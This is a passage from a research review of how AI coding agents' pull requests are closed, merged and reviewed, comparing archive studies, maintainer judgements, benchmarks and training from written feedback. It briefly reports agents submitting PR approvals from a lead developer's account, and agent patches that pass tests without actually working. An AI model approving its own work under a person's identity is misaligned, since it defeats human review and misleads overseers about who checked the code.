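Peralta and colleagues used broader categories, which made agreement easier. They started with 11,048 closed or merged PRs from repositories with at least 500 stars and removed 1,249 that had no human comments, to focus on decisions made by people, though some closures without visible comments remained. They read a sample of 717 from the remaining 9,799 PRs, 353 closed and 364 merged.

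Only 35.7% of the closures showed a technical failure by the agent. One Copilot PR in Microsoft's dotnet/aspire project was closed after long discussion, several commits and repeated CI runs, none of which appears in its label.

Reviewers helped with 15.4% of the merged pull requests, while 79.1% showed no feedback. The reviewers' corrections usually concerned missing tests, CI settings or the project's conventions, and seldom the main function of the code.

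A merge without feedback could mean that the code was good or that nobody looked closely. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the account that submitted an agent PR also merged it in 77.5% of cases, compared with 57.6% for human PRs. Many of these merges therefore show only that a developer was satisfied with their own agent's work.

### Devin and Codex

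The sample that Peralta and colleagues read shows how much the meaning of a label can vary between agents.

| | Devin | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Closed PRs read | 153 | 113 |
| Visible technical failure | 24.2% | 47.8% |
| Workflow cause | 45.1% | 16.8% |
| No visible reason | 30.7% | 35.4% |
| Merged PRs read | 107 | 167 |
| Reviewer feedback or commits | 23.4% | 0.6% |
| No visible feedback | 69.2% | 98.8% |

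A closed Codex PR was twice as likely as a closed Devin PR to show a technical failure. Part of this difference is probably because Devin automatically closes inactive PRs, which adds closures unrelated to the code. Another part may be because Codex users can discard abandoned tasks and experiments privately, before they become PRs.

The unexplained closures make the share of technical failures quite uncertain. If none of them were technical failures, the share would stay at 24% for Devin and 48% for Codex. If all of them were, it would rise to 55% and 83%. A team that used closed PRs as examples of bad code would probably mislabel fewer of Codex's than of Devin's, but it would need to read some of them to know how many.

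The merges differ even more. Peralta and colleagues suggest this is partly because Devin and Copilot more often worked in repositories with strict checks and several rounds of review.

### Which causes recur, and which could teach an agent something

The next table groups the reasons from four of the studies into common categories. The grouping is approximate because the studies defined their categories differently. Abujadallah and colleagues, for example, used "wrong approach" for some fixes that others might call superseded. The table omits the study by Peralta and colleagues because its categories are too broad.

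| Reason for closure | Ehsani and colleagues (562 PRs) | Alam and colleagues (326 bug fixes) | Abujadallah and colleagues (306 bug fixes) | Nakashima and colleagues (545 PRs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate or superseded | 25% | 22% | 6% | 9% |
| Failed tests, build or deployment | 18% | 23% | 7% | not counted |
| Wrong, incomplete or badly designed | 6% | 15% | 10% | 2% |
| Unwanted, low priority or obsolete | 4% | 13% | 1% | 3% |
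| Inactive, unreviewed or unexplained | 41% | 23% | 67% | 78% |
| Other | 6% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

Duplicate work and inactivity appear in every study. Failed tests are common wherever researchers looked for them. Nakashima and colleagues read only the review discussions, so a PR with a failed check and no comment would count as unexplained. The studies differ most in how many closures lack a reason, partly because some teams searched further than others. Alam and colleagues, for instance, followed links to other issues and PRs to see whether a different change had solved the problem.

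People submit duplicate PRs too. Nakashima and colleagues also read 109 closed PRs written by people and found that the project had chosen another solution in 15.6% of them, compared with 9.2% of the agents' closed PRs. A duplicate's code may be good, so training a model to avoid that kind of code would teach it the wrong thing. The team can learn to check for existing work before assigning the task.

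Failed tests are the easiest cause to learn from. The CI log usually shows which test failed and the error, so the agent can often repair the code without a reviewer's help. Abujadallah and colleagues recommend that teams put instructions for running tests in the agent's instruction file, but they didn't test whether this helps. Their study also includes CI failures caused by faulty infrastructure, and an agent can't learn anything about its code from those.

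An agent can learn something from the rejection of a wrong or incomplete fix if a reviewer has written down what was wrong. The rejection of an unwanted feature applies less widely, because another project might welcome the same change, so it is more useful for steering an agent within one project than for training a model that serves thousands of projects. A pull request that fails through inactivity provides very little evidence about its code.

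Failed tests and faulty code account for 24% of the closures that Ehsani and colleagues read, 39% of those in Alam and colleagues' sample and 17% of those in Abujadallah and colleagues'. Peralta and colleagues' figure of 35.7% is within this range. All these figures are minimums, since some unexplained closures may also have involved bad code.

Review discussions show more specifically why agent PRs fail. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) read 60 agent PRs, half of them unmerged. The main obstacle was disagreement over design in 10 of the 30 unmerged PRs, an incomplete solution in 7, and failed CI in only 2. Nachuma and Zibran chose some of the cases deliberately, so these proportions don't apply to agent PRs in general. The findings still suggest that studies based on test results and closing messages can miss objections to an agent's design.

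Finding out afterwards why a pull request was closed is slow. Alam and colleagues spent about 100 hours of work on their 326 closed pull requests, or 18 minutes each, and still found no explanation for some of them.

### What the archives cannot show

A public record rarely shows what people intended. Nachuma and Zibran note that AIDev doesn't distinguish PRs an agent opened on its own initiative from those a person requested. Nor can every PR that was only a test of the tool be identified from the dataset. Nakashima and colleagues classified 2.9% of the agents' closures as experiments, but they could recognise an experiment only if something on the page revealed it.

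The archive covers only public repositories, so it has no data on private company projects, where reviewers may be paid to deal with an agent's PRs and can discuss them in person. It also leaves out projects that prohibit AI-written PRs, as Yoshioka and colleagues point out, so the maintainers most opposed to agents are missing from the figures.

Comparisons within the archive don't establish what caused a merge. Nachuma and Zibran found that receiving at least one review was the strongest predictor of merging. Reviews may help PRs succeed, but reviewers may also choose PRs that already look promising. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.8% lower odds of merging for agent PRs and 2.7% higher odds for human ones. Flawed PRs attract more comments, so this result doesn't mean reviewers should comment less on agents' work.

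*Merged, Not Measured* shows how an apparent difference in quality can come from the rules for merging. In five repositories, people merged 41% of agent PRs, nearly all of them Devin's, and 80% of human PRs. The gap remained after the analysis controlled for the size of the change, the repository and the author's relationship to the project. But human authors often merged their own work without anyone's approval. When the analysis counted only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people. Once another person had approved a PR, the merge rate was almost the same in both groups, at 95% and 96%.

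In one of these repositories, airbytehq/airbyte, other people approved only 17 of 162 human PRs, yet 152 were merged. Authors merged 136 of the unapproved ones themselves. Of the 97 agent PRs without approval, only 8 were merged. The higher human merge rate there mostly reflects who was able to merge PRs. This doesn't prove that the agents' code was just as good, because reviewers may have held the two groups to different standards, and across the five repositories other people approved 35% of agent PRs and 53% of human PRs.

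A stronger test of cause and effect looks at the same people using different models for reasons outside their control. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examines such a case. A US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Hua followed 297 of these developers and compared them with 8,908 who had never used Fable 5. The share of PRs merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95% confidence interval: −1.4 to 4.3).

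The merge rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, these developers were already merging 92.7% of their PRs within a week, and about two thirds of the PRs were in their own repositories. In a sample of 2,019 PRs from the study, 95% had been merged by the person who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A better model might have saved these developers time or produced sounder code without raising the merge rate, because they would have merged most of the PRs anyway.

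## Pull requests closed with no reason given

In most studies, between a third and two thirds of closed agent PRs have nothing on the page that explains the closure. The share depends heavily on where the researchers looked for a reason.

### How many closures are unexplained

The earliest figure for PRs closed without explanation comes from *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, September 2025). The researchers searched GitHub for PRs with the phrase "Generated with Claude Code" in the description and kept 567 that they could match with human PRs by the same contributors. Developers had merged 475 of the Claude Code PRs and closed the other 92. Two people read the review comments on those 92 and found no explanation for 59 of them (64.1%).

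Of the 33 explained closures, 11 were closed because a different solution was chosen, five had been opened only to trigger automatic checks, and four had technical faults such as a bug or a poor design. Watanabe and colleagues concluded that rejections mostly came from the project's circumstances rather than flaws in the code. But if only eight of the 59 unexplained closures had been due to technical faults, such faults would have been the most common known cause.

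Nakashima and colleagues applied the same list of reasons to AIDev. They took 109 closed PRs from each of the five agents and 109 from a set of human authors. They chose that number because Claude Code had only 109 closed PRs in the data. They found no reason in the review discussions for 444 of the 654 closures, or 67.9%.

| Who wrote the PR | Unexplained closures |
|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 82.6% |
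| Copilot | 80.7% |
| Devin | 49.5% |
| Claude Code | 49.5% |
| All five agents | 69.0% |
| People | 62.4% |

Human PRs were closed without explanation almost as often as agents' PRs, so the lack of explanation is mostly not specific to AI. With 109 human PRs in the sample, the 6.6-point gap could easily be due to chance (95% interval: roughly −3 to 16). The 69.0% figure for agents weights each agent equally, although Codex had 27 times as many closed PRs as Claude Code. Weighting each agent by its number of closed PRs raises the figure to about 72%.

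Devin's share is lower mostly because it closes its own inactive PRs and posts a comment to that effect, which counts as a reason. Without those comments, 81.6% of its closures would be unexplained, about the same as for Codex.

Later studies found smaller shares. One of them, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* by Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), covers 219 closed security-related PRs.

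| Study | Closed PRs read | Where the readers looked | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 654, including 109 by people | Review discussions | 67.9% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | Review comments | 64.1% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes | Discussions, CI results, linked material | 49.3% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | Any meaningful human response | 41% (38% of the 600 drawn) |
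| Rabbi and colleagues | 219 security changes | Reviewers' comments | 38.8% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | Comments, CI results, closing context | 33.1% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 bug fixes | Comments, code, commits, linked PRs | 4.0% |

Only a little of the spread comes from which PRs each team kept. Peralta and colleagues dropped PRs without human comments, which cut their closures from 4,274 to 3,620. Even if all 654 dropped closures had been unexplained, putting them back would raise the unexplained share only to about 43%. Abujadallah and colleagues left out Codex, whose PRs are often closed without explanation. At the rates Nakashima and colleagues found for the remaining agents, about 66% of those agents' closures would still have been unexplained.

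How each study defined an unexplained closure matters more. Ehsani and colleagues counted PRs that no person had meaningfully responded to, which is different from counting PRs closed without a stated reason. Several research teams accepted a failed test as the reason for a closure, even if nobody had mentioned it.

Estimates of the share of closed Codex PRs with no stated reason vary widely. Nakashima and colleagues put it at 82.6%, Peralta and colleagues at 35.4%, and Rabbi and colleagues at 56.2% of the 16 they read. Alam and colleagues found none, and attributed 50 of their 91 closed Codex fixes to failed tests. The Codex entries in their table add up to 108 rather than 91, so a few must be wrong, but the row for failed tests matches the total given elsewhere in the paper. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from Codex PRs that had a failed test and no comment, and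 the test may not be why those were closed.

### Who closes a pull request without a word

Most unexplained closures in AIDev seem to be withdrawals by the PR's author. A developer who assigns a task to an agent and then drops the result has nobody to explain the decision to. Nakashima and colleagues tested whether closure by the author could identify unexplained closures. Their published accuracy figures imply that authors closed about 550 of the 654 PRs themselves, including nearly nine in ten of the unexplained ones. Yoshioka and colleagues similarly found that the account submitting an agent PR usually also merges it.

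A developer who withdraws a PR without giving a reason may have done so because the code was bad, so an unexplained closure can still be evidence of poor quality. But many PRs are withdrawn for other reasons. Some were experiments, and others were opened only to run the project's CI.

Software closes PRs too. Devin's ready-made automation *Stale PR Cleanup* checks weekly for PRs that have been inactive for longer than a set period, then reminds the author, updates the PR to match the current code, or closes it. If the closing message mentions inactivity, a researcher can classify the PR but still can't tell from the message why everybody stopped working on it.

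Sometimes the reason is given elsewhere, such as in a team's chat or the discussion of another PR. In a few projects, a closed PR may even have been accepted. GitHub recognises a merge by matching the PR's commits with those that enter the codebase. In the PHP project, developers often edit the commit message first, for example to add a reference to the PR, which changes the commit's identifier and prevents the match. The PR is then marked "Closed" although the project has taken its code, as a participant explains in *Merging pull requests instead of closing them*, a discussion among PHP's developers.

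Maintainers may also stay silent to save time. Raskin and colleagues suggest that some grow tired after handling many poor PRs, while others may have a policy of not replying, to avoid feeding trolls. There is no direct evidence for either explanation yet.

### Trying to recover the reason

None of the teams in the comparison above asked the people who had closed the PRs why they did so. The reasons recovered by each method therefore can't be checked against the real ones, and high agreement between readers doesn't show that they are correct. Two people who see the same failed test will probably both write "failed test", whatever the person closing the PR had in mind.

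Nakashima and colleagues tried to predict which closures would be unexplained so that researchers could remove them before reading. They tested combinations of three clues: whether the author closed the PR, whether it closed quickly, and whether the person who closed it left a comment. The best combination scored 69.0% on macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives explained and unexplained closures equal weight.

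They recommend two filters. The error rates below follow approximately from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| | Self-closed within 7 days | Closed within 45 days, no comment from the closer |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Unexplained closures removed | about 80% | about 52% |
| Explained closures removed by mistake | about 42% | about 3% |
| Unexplained share of what is left | about 42% | about 51% |

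The seven-day filter loses a lot of useful material. For example, it would remove a PR whose author closed it the same day with a note that it was too large. The remaining PRs would overstate the role of slow decisions and outside reviewers. The 45-day filter is much safer, but half of the PRs it keeps are still unexplained. Nakashima and colleagues also tested both filters on the same 654 PRs they had based them on, so both may do worse on new data.

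Self-closing is hard to define for agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that some agents submit PRs from the account of the user who started them, while others use their own account. When a developer decides to drop an agent's PR, GitHub therefore shows the author closing it if the agent used the developer's account, but shows somebody else closing it if the agent used its own, even though the decision is the same.

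An account name may not even show whether a person acted. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where 342 PRs from the lead developer's account showed no sign of an agent, but session records showed that agents had opened 330 of them. Agents had also submitted all 86 approvals from that account. An agent could also be responsible for a closure from such an account.

CI logs may help explain why a PR was closed, but a failed check may be a result of abandonment rather than the reason for it. An analyst can test whether a check explains closures by comparing how often it fails in closed and merged PRs from the same project. If it fails in 40% of closed PRs and 35% of merged ones, it can't explain many of the closures.

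Passing tests don't prove that the code is correct either. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes wrong changes that the tests accept, such as a fix that handles the reported case but breaks a nearby one that no test covers. If a reviewer noticed the fault and closed the PR without comment, the record would look like good code rejected for no clear reason.

Another approach is to look for a different PR that did the same job, as Alam and colleagues did. They concluded that one closed PR, a fix for an error in Microsoft's Orleans framework, became unnecessary when another PR improved the same code. This method is good at showing that the project solved the problem some other way, but it can reverse cause and effect. A maintainer may have judged the agent's fix poor and written the second PR for that reason, in which case calling the first PR a duplicate would hide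 a real failure.

A language model could also read the whole PR and guess the reason. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) tested models on an easier task, predicting whether a PR was rejected at all. It used closed and merged security PRs, of which 38.5% had been rejected. A small language model trained for the task found 85% of the rejected PRs and had an F1 score of 0.64 for them. Labelling every PR as rejected would score about 0.56, so the gain is modest. The figures also imply that people had merged roughly half of the PRs the model marked as rejected. GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted without special training, did worse.

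Current models are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini and would probably predict better, but they would still lack information about the chat messages, plans and personal trust that influence many decisions. A model asked for a reason will also usually give one. If a test is missing, the model may write that the project closed the PR for lack of tests, and a reader could not tell from the result whether this was a guess or a reason given by a maintainer.

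### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Maintainers closed most of the PRs flagged as "AI slop", unlike the silent withdrawals in AIDev, which authors closed themselves. The earliest flagged PR that Raskin and colleagues found dates from July 2024. They found at most five a month until September 2025, when the number rose to 13, and then to 50 in October. It fell at the end of the year, then rose to its peak in May 2026. Part of the rise may be due to wider use of the word "slop", which the search relied on.

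Projects merged only 11 of the 1,786 PRs. The 1,748 closed PRs stayed open for a median of about six hours, but a minority stayed open much longer and raised the average to 3.25 days. The median flagged PR had one commit and changed two files, the same as in a large collection of PRs from before AI coding tools.

In Raskin and colleagues' table, 439 of the 1,779 PRs that were still online when they read them, or about 25%, had no stated reason. That is the largest category, but far from the majority they claim in the text. The true share may be higher, because the table has only 1,760 entries for those 1,779 PRs, even though a PR could have several reasons. PRs without a reason were concentrated in two projects, huggingface/transformers and pallets/click, where they made up about 46% of the flagged PRs, compared with about 10% elsewhere.

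The label is a partial reason, since it shows that a maintainer thought the PR was low-value AI output, but it doesn't identify the fault. Many of the fuller reasons don't either. In 117 cases the only reason the maintainer gave was that the PR looked AI-generated, in 141 the PR broke the project's rules on AI, and in 82 the maintainer objected to the author's profile. Together with nine objections to AI on principle, these make up 30% of the reasons maintainers gave. They could teach a contributor to disclose AI use or avoid a project, but training a model on them would teach it nothing about whether its code worked.

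Future studies may include fewer of these PRs. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* announced that administrators will soon be able to archive PRs, which hides low-quality ones from the main list. Seven of the flagged PRs disappeared from GitHub after Raskin and colleagues collected them but before the team read them.

### If silence counts as bad code

Anyone who trains or steers an agent on closed PRs has to decide how to treat those closed without a stated reason. The simplest choice is to count them all as bad code. In the data of Nakashima and colleagues, this rule would label about 36% of Copilot's decided PRs and 11% of those written by people as bad code, solely because nobody explained the closure. It would also count Copilot's abandoned drafts as bad code.

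Unexplained closures do more harm when they are more common for some kinds of work than for others. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 small changes and 1,000 large ones, and 20% of each contain bad code. Reviewers explain half of the closures for bad code. Developers also close 300 sound large changes without comment, because they were experiments or someone split them into smaller PRs.

| | Small changes | Large changes |
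|---|---|---|
| Sound and merged | 800 | 500 |
| Bad, closed with a reason | 100 | 100 |
| Bad, closed silently | 100 | 100 |
| Sound, closed silently | 0 | 300 |

The next table shows how much bad code a learner would find under different rules for silent closures.

| Rule | Small changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 20% | 20% |
| Count every silent closure as bad | 20% | 50% |
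| Leave silent closures out | 11% | 17% |
| Count each silent closure as 40% bad | 14% | 26% |
| Use separate weights for small and large changes | 20% | 20% |

Treating unexplained closures as evidence of bad code makes large changes look far worse than small ones. A model trained this way would learn to keep its changes small, even when a task needed a large one. A team that used the same figures to decide what to assign its agent might stop giving it large tasks. The training experiments described earlier suggest that wrongful closures do less harm than wrongful merges, but here the agent would avoid useful work.

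Leaving out silent closures removes most of this error. It suits a team that wants reliable examples of bad code, because each remaining example comes with a reason that someone can check. But it makes the agent look better than it is, so it is a poor way to calculate a merge rate. In the data of Nakashima and colleagues, it would raise Copilot's merge rate from 55% to about 86% and Codex's from 86% to 97%.

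Down-weighting keeps the silent closures but counts each one only partly against the agent. In the example, 200 of the 500 silent closures involved bad code, so a single weight of 40% is correct on average. But that weight counts silent closures of large changes too heavily, and it makes the gap between small and large changes wider than leaving the silent closures out would. Down-weighting works only if each kind of change has its own weight, which here is 100% for small changes and 25% for large ones.

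No public archive contains those weights. A company could estimate them by picking silent closures at random and asking the people who closed them why. Fifty answers for each kind of work would give a margin of error of about 14 points, enough to tell 25% from 100%. People would have to answer soon after closing the PR, while they still remembered the reason, and those who don't reply could differ from those who do.

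A model can also treat the outcome as unknown and still learn from the rest of the record. Wang and colleagues trained their critic this way, including on segments that had neither a merge label nor a survival label. It could learn from these because a language model had checked each one for 24 features, such as skipped tests or a frustrated reply from the user, without seeing whether the PR was merged. The same approach would let a model learn from visible mistakes in silently closed PRs without assuming that those mistakes caused the closure.

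A team that closes its own agents' PRs has an easier option, which is to record why. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that reviewers add a single tag, such as "risk", "test" or "design", when they close a PR. The list would also need tags such as "experiment" and "replaced" for withdrawn PRs, since often only the developer who assigned the task knows that the code was fine.

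## Controlled tests of human judgement and of written reasons

An archived PR may have been closed because the reviewer disliked the code, but also because a timer expired, the PR duplicated another, or plans changed. Experiments can separate reviewers' opinions of the code from these other reasons by asking maintainers to judge patches (sets of code edits) without telling them who wrote each one. Other experiments compare models that learn from scores alone with models that also get written feedback, which gives some idea of how much written reasons help.

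### Maintainers and tests judging the same patches

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the most direct comparison of maintainers' judgements with test results. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An agent receives an issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch. According to Epoch AI, the grader then checks that the tests that failed before the original fix now pass and that those that already passed still do.

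METR recruited four maintainers, two from the machine learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers saw each patch as a PR in a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. They either accepted the patch or requested changes, named their main objection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

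After a correction for inconsistent reviewing, the share of patches that maintainers would merge was 24.2 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the large gap for pytest could equally be due to a strict reviewer or a strict project.

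The setting differed from normal review in ways that could bias the result in either direction. CI would not run on such old versions of the code, so the maintainers had no automatic checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed a grader. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents, but the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. A request for changes usually starts another round of work, so these refusals are milder than closing the pull request. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems.

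### Merged human code as a baseline

To measure how often maintainers refuse good code, METR mixed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, in with the AI-written ones. The maintainers knew that some of the patches came from people, but not which ones. They accepted 68% of the human patches.

Much of this disagreement was over finishing touches. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. They may also have rejected some patches because standards had risen since the original merge.

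METR corrects for this strictness by dividing each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets a corrected rate of 50%. Without the correction, the average gap is 34.9 points. The two published gaps imply that about 57.6% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 22.7%, assuming they refused every patch that failed. The correction raises the merge rate to 33.4%. Among patches that passed the tests, maintainers refused about 61% before the correction and 42% after it.

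The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its true value could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some patches that were already part of their project, which would make the baseline too high and the correction too small.

The division also assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should refuse. If they accepted 20% of such patches, about 40% of the agents' test-passing patches would deserve merging, instead of 58%.

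Wrongful acceptance happens elsewhere. Of the 30 merged performance fixes by agents measured in *Merged, Not Measured*, 9 brought no significant gain or made the code slower. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, reports that the odds of a verified follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for 6,774 merged agent PRs as for human PRs from the same projects and period.

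METR's figures allow a rough comparison with the archive labels. If maintainers accept 68% of good patches and between 0% and 20% of bad ones, each decision provides 0.17 to 0.44 bits about whether a patch that passed the tests deserves merging. The archive labels provided 0.04 to 0.21 bits about a slightly different question, whether the agent's work fell short. METR's higher range makes sense because its maintainers had read every patch they judged.

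### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers objected for three main reasons: the patch did not properly solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. The tests missed the first two kinds of fault. The third includes wordy code and ignored project conventions, which tests rarely check.

A task from FrontierCode, a later benchmark, shows how code can work correctly and still be unacceptable. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a project whose maintainer wanted every warning to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user would see the same text either way. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a reason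 to refuse the patch.

People and tests agree more often on narrower questions. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security vulnerabilities, an expert checked whether each of 100 test-passing patches fixed its vulnerability and judged only 8 to be incomplete. The expert did not assess whether a project would want the code.

Tests can also reject good patches. OpenAI points out that tests taken from a PR may be too strict because they were written to check one particular change. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch. The sample was not random, but it suggests that the maintainers mostly added objections and seldom overturned a test failure.

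The reasons also showed progress that was not visible in the acceptance rates. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches had gone from failing the tests to having only quality problems.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated METR's experiment with models from 2026. FrontierCode comes closest. More than 20 maintainers wrote its tasks and turned their own standards into fixed criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and lesser faults lower its score. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks.

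Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. A patch can meet every blocking criterion and still lose points, so the share of patches that met them all must be at least as high as these scores. The scores show that newer agents still often miss what maintainers ask for, but they can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because the tasks are much harder than METR's, whose original fixes averaged about 17 changed lines.

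Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure agents, though its own model, SWE-2, scored only 23.9%. The benchmark also gives reason to doubt merged code as a standard, because Cognition's checks often found subtle faults in the original human solutions. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the PR the project merged.

Everyday merge rates provide little evidence of whether the gap has narrowed. Hua compared developers' PRs from the week before they switched to a new Claude model with those from the week after. In six of these upgrades, the new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to METR's, but none of the six changed the merge rate by a statistically significant amount. As with the loss of Fable 5, the merge rate had almost no room to rise.

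### From a reviewer's sentence to changed weights

Suppose the maintainer in the `LOG_WARNING()` example had written, "Send every line of a warning through the new function." The agent would then know the fault and the remedy, which it would have to guess from a bare refusal. By the earlier estimate, a stated cause conveys up to 3.3 bits of information, but this helps only if the model can use it.

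Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed a training method that turns such a sentence into changes in a model's weights. They illustrate it with a small example:

1. A user asks the model for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model answers with `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n.
2. The feedback is "Don't include n."
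3. The same model then gets the question together with the feedback. It doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the training program calculates how likely the model would now be to produce each token of its old answer.
4. Most tokens, such as the function's name, remain about as likely as before. The tokens that make the range include n become much less likely.
5. The training program adjusts the weights so that the model, given only the question, moves towards the probabilities it had with the feedback in view.

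Each token's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the feedback to its probability without it. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 90% to 10%, the score is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. If the probability stays the same, the score is 0 and training doesn't adjust that choice.

GRPO, the group-comparison method described earlier, can't single out tokens like this. If one of eight attempts succeeds, every token in the seven failed attempts, including the correct ones, gets the same score of 0 − 1/8 = −0.125. If all eight fail, GRPO learns nothing, so written feedback can help most on problems the model has never solved. On very hard programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues' method found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

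### Results with and without text

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead have a small model answer a question, receive a critique from a much larger model, and try again. Training then makes the small model more likely to give its successful second answers on the first try. In another version, the small model learns to predict the critique.

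*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) revises a model's instructions, much as the .NET maintainers did by hand, without changing its weights. The program tries the current instructions on a few tasks and collects the scores along with text such as error messages. A language model reads the results and proposes new instructions, which the program keeps for further testing only if they score better on the same tasks.

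| Experiment | Task | Learning from scores | Learning with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | Programming contest problems | 41.2% | 48.8% |
| Song and colleagues | Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 37.3% | 80.2% (second attempts), 88.0% (predicted critiques) |
| Song and colleagues | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 52.6% | 54.8% (second attempts), 56.7% (predicted critiques) |
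| Agrawal and colleagues | Average of six tasks | 48.9% | 54.9% |

Learning from text also took fewer attempts. The programming model matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Agrawal and colleagues used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. But on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, GRPO scored 38% and the revised instructions scored 32%.

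These comparisons change more than the feedback, so they probably overstate what the text itself contributes. Agrawal and colleagues compare revised instructions with revised weights, and their result depends heavily on how the program searches. The program normally keeps any set of instructions that does best on at least one task. When it always built on the single best set, the average gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1 with the same feedback.

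In a cleaner comparison, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, and kept the rest of the training the same. With this change, the model trained on second attempts did worse on both the logic puzzles and the mathematics, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic had 235 billion weights and the learner 8 billion, so some of the gain from critiques may have come from the critic's greater knowledge. Code review is similar in that a maintainer usually knows things about the project that the agent does not.

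When Song and colleagues simply rewarded a model for its attempts before and after feedback, its first answers to the logic puzzles were correct 35.2% of the time, no better than when it was trained with scores alone. The model could learn to respond to a critique without learning to avoid the mistake. An agent that fixes its PR after a comment may likewise repeat the fault in its next PR.

Hübotter and colleagues also tested which kind of feedback helped. On these problems, error messages and failed tests helped little without a correct solution. With only the error messages and failed tests, their model reached 39.9% after 60 training steps, slightly below the 41.2% that GRPO eventually achieved. With only a correct solution from one of the model's other attempts, it reached 42.6%, and with both, 48.3%.

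The model also has to be capable enough to use the feedback. In the same experiments, the advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with text than with scores alone. Today's coding agents are far larger, so this should be less of a problem.

### Applying the results to code review

CI, too, produces error messages and failed tests, so the programming results are better evidence for training on CI logs than for training on reviewers' comments. Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding explanations written by human graders, but the feedback in their experiments came from automatic evaluation.

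A closed PR often lacks the successful example that helped so much in those experiments. Duplicates could be an exception, because if a project closes an agent's PR when another PR solved the same problem, the merged PR could serve as the example. Duplicates made up about a quarter of the closures in two of the archive studies. Nobody has yet shown that using merged PRs this way works, and the two PRs may differ for reasons unrelated to quality.

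Reviewers also write much less than these experiments' critics, which respond to every failed attempt. Some reviewers give reasons that don't mention the code, such as "looks AI to me" (an example in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*). Those reasons don't show a model which line to change.

Clear comments that apply to only one project, such as those rejecting an unwanted feature, suit an instruction file better than training, because a model trained on "Don't include n" might leave out n for everyone. But instructions have limits too. In Song and colleagues' tests, a method meant to improve answers through text alone left the score on the logic puzzles at 5.5%, about the same as the untrained model's.

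Pooling many comments can help separate general rules from one reviewer's preferences. *Learning From Developers* (2026) draws on ten years of patch review in the memory subsystem of Linux. The researchers used the results to design FLINT, which checks new patches against a set of rules. Its false alarm rate was 1.6 times lower than that of the approach they compared it with, and it found two problems in a recent version of Linux. FLINT doesn't train the agents that write patches, but a team could put similar rules in an agent's instructions.

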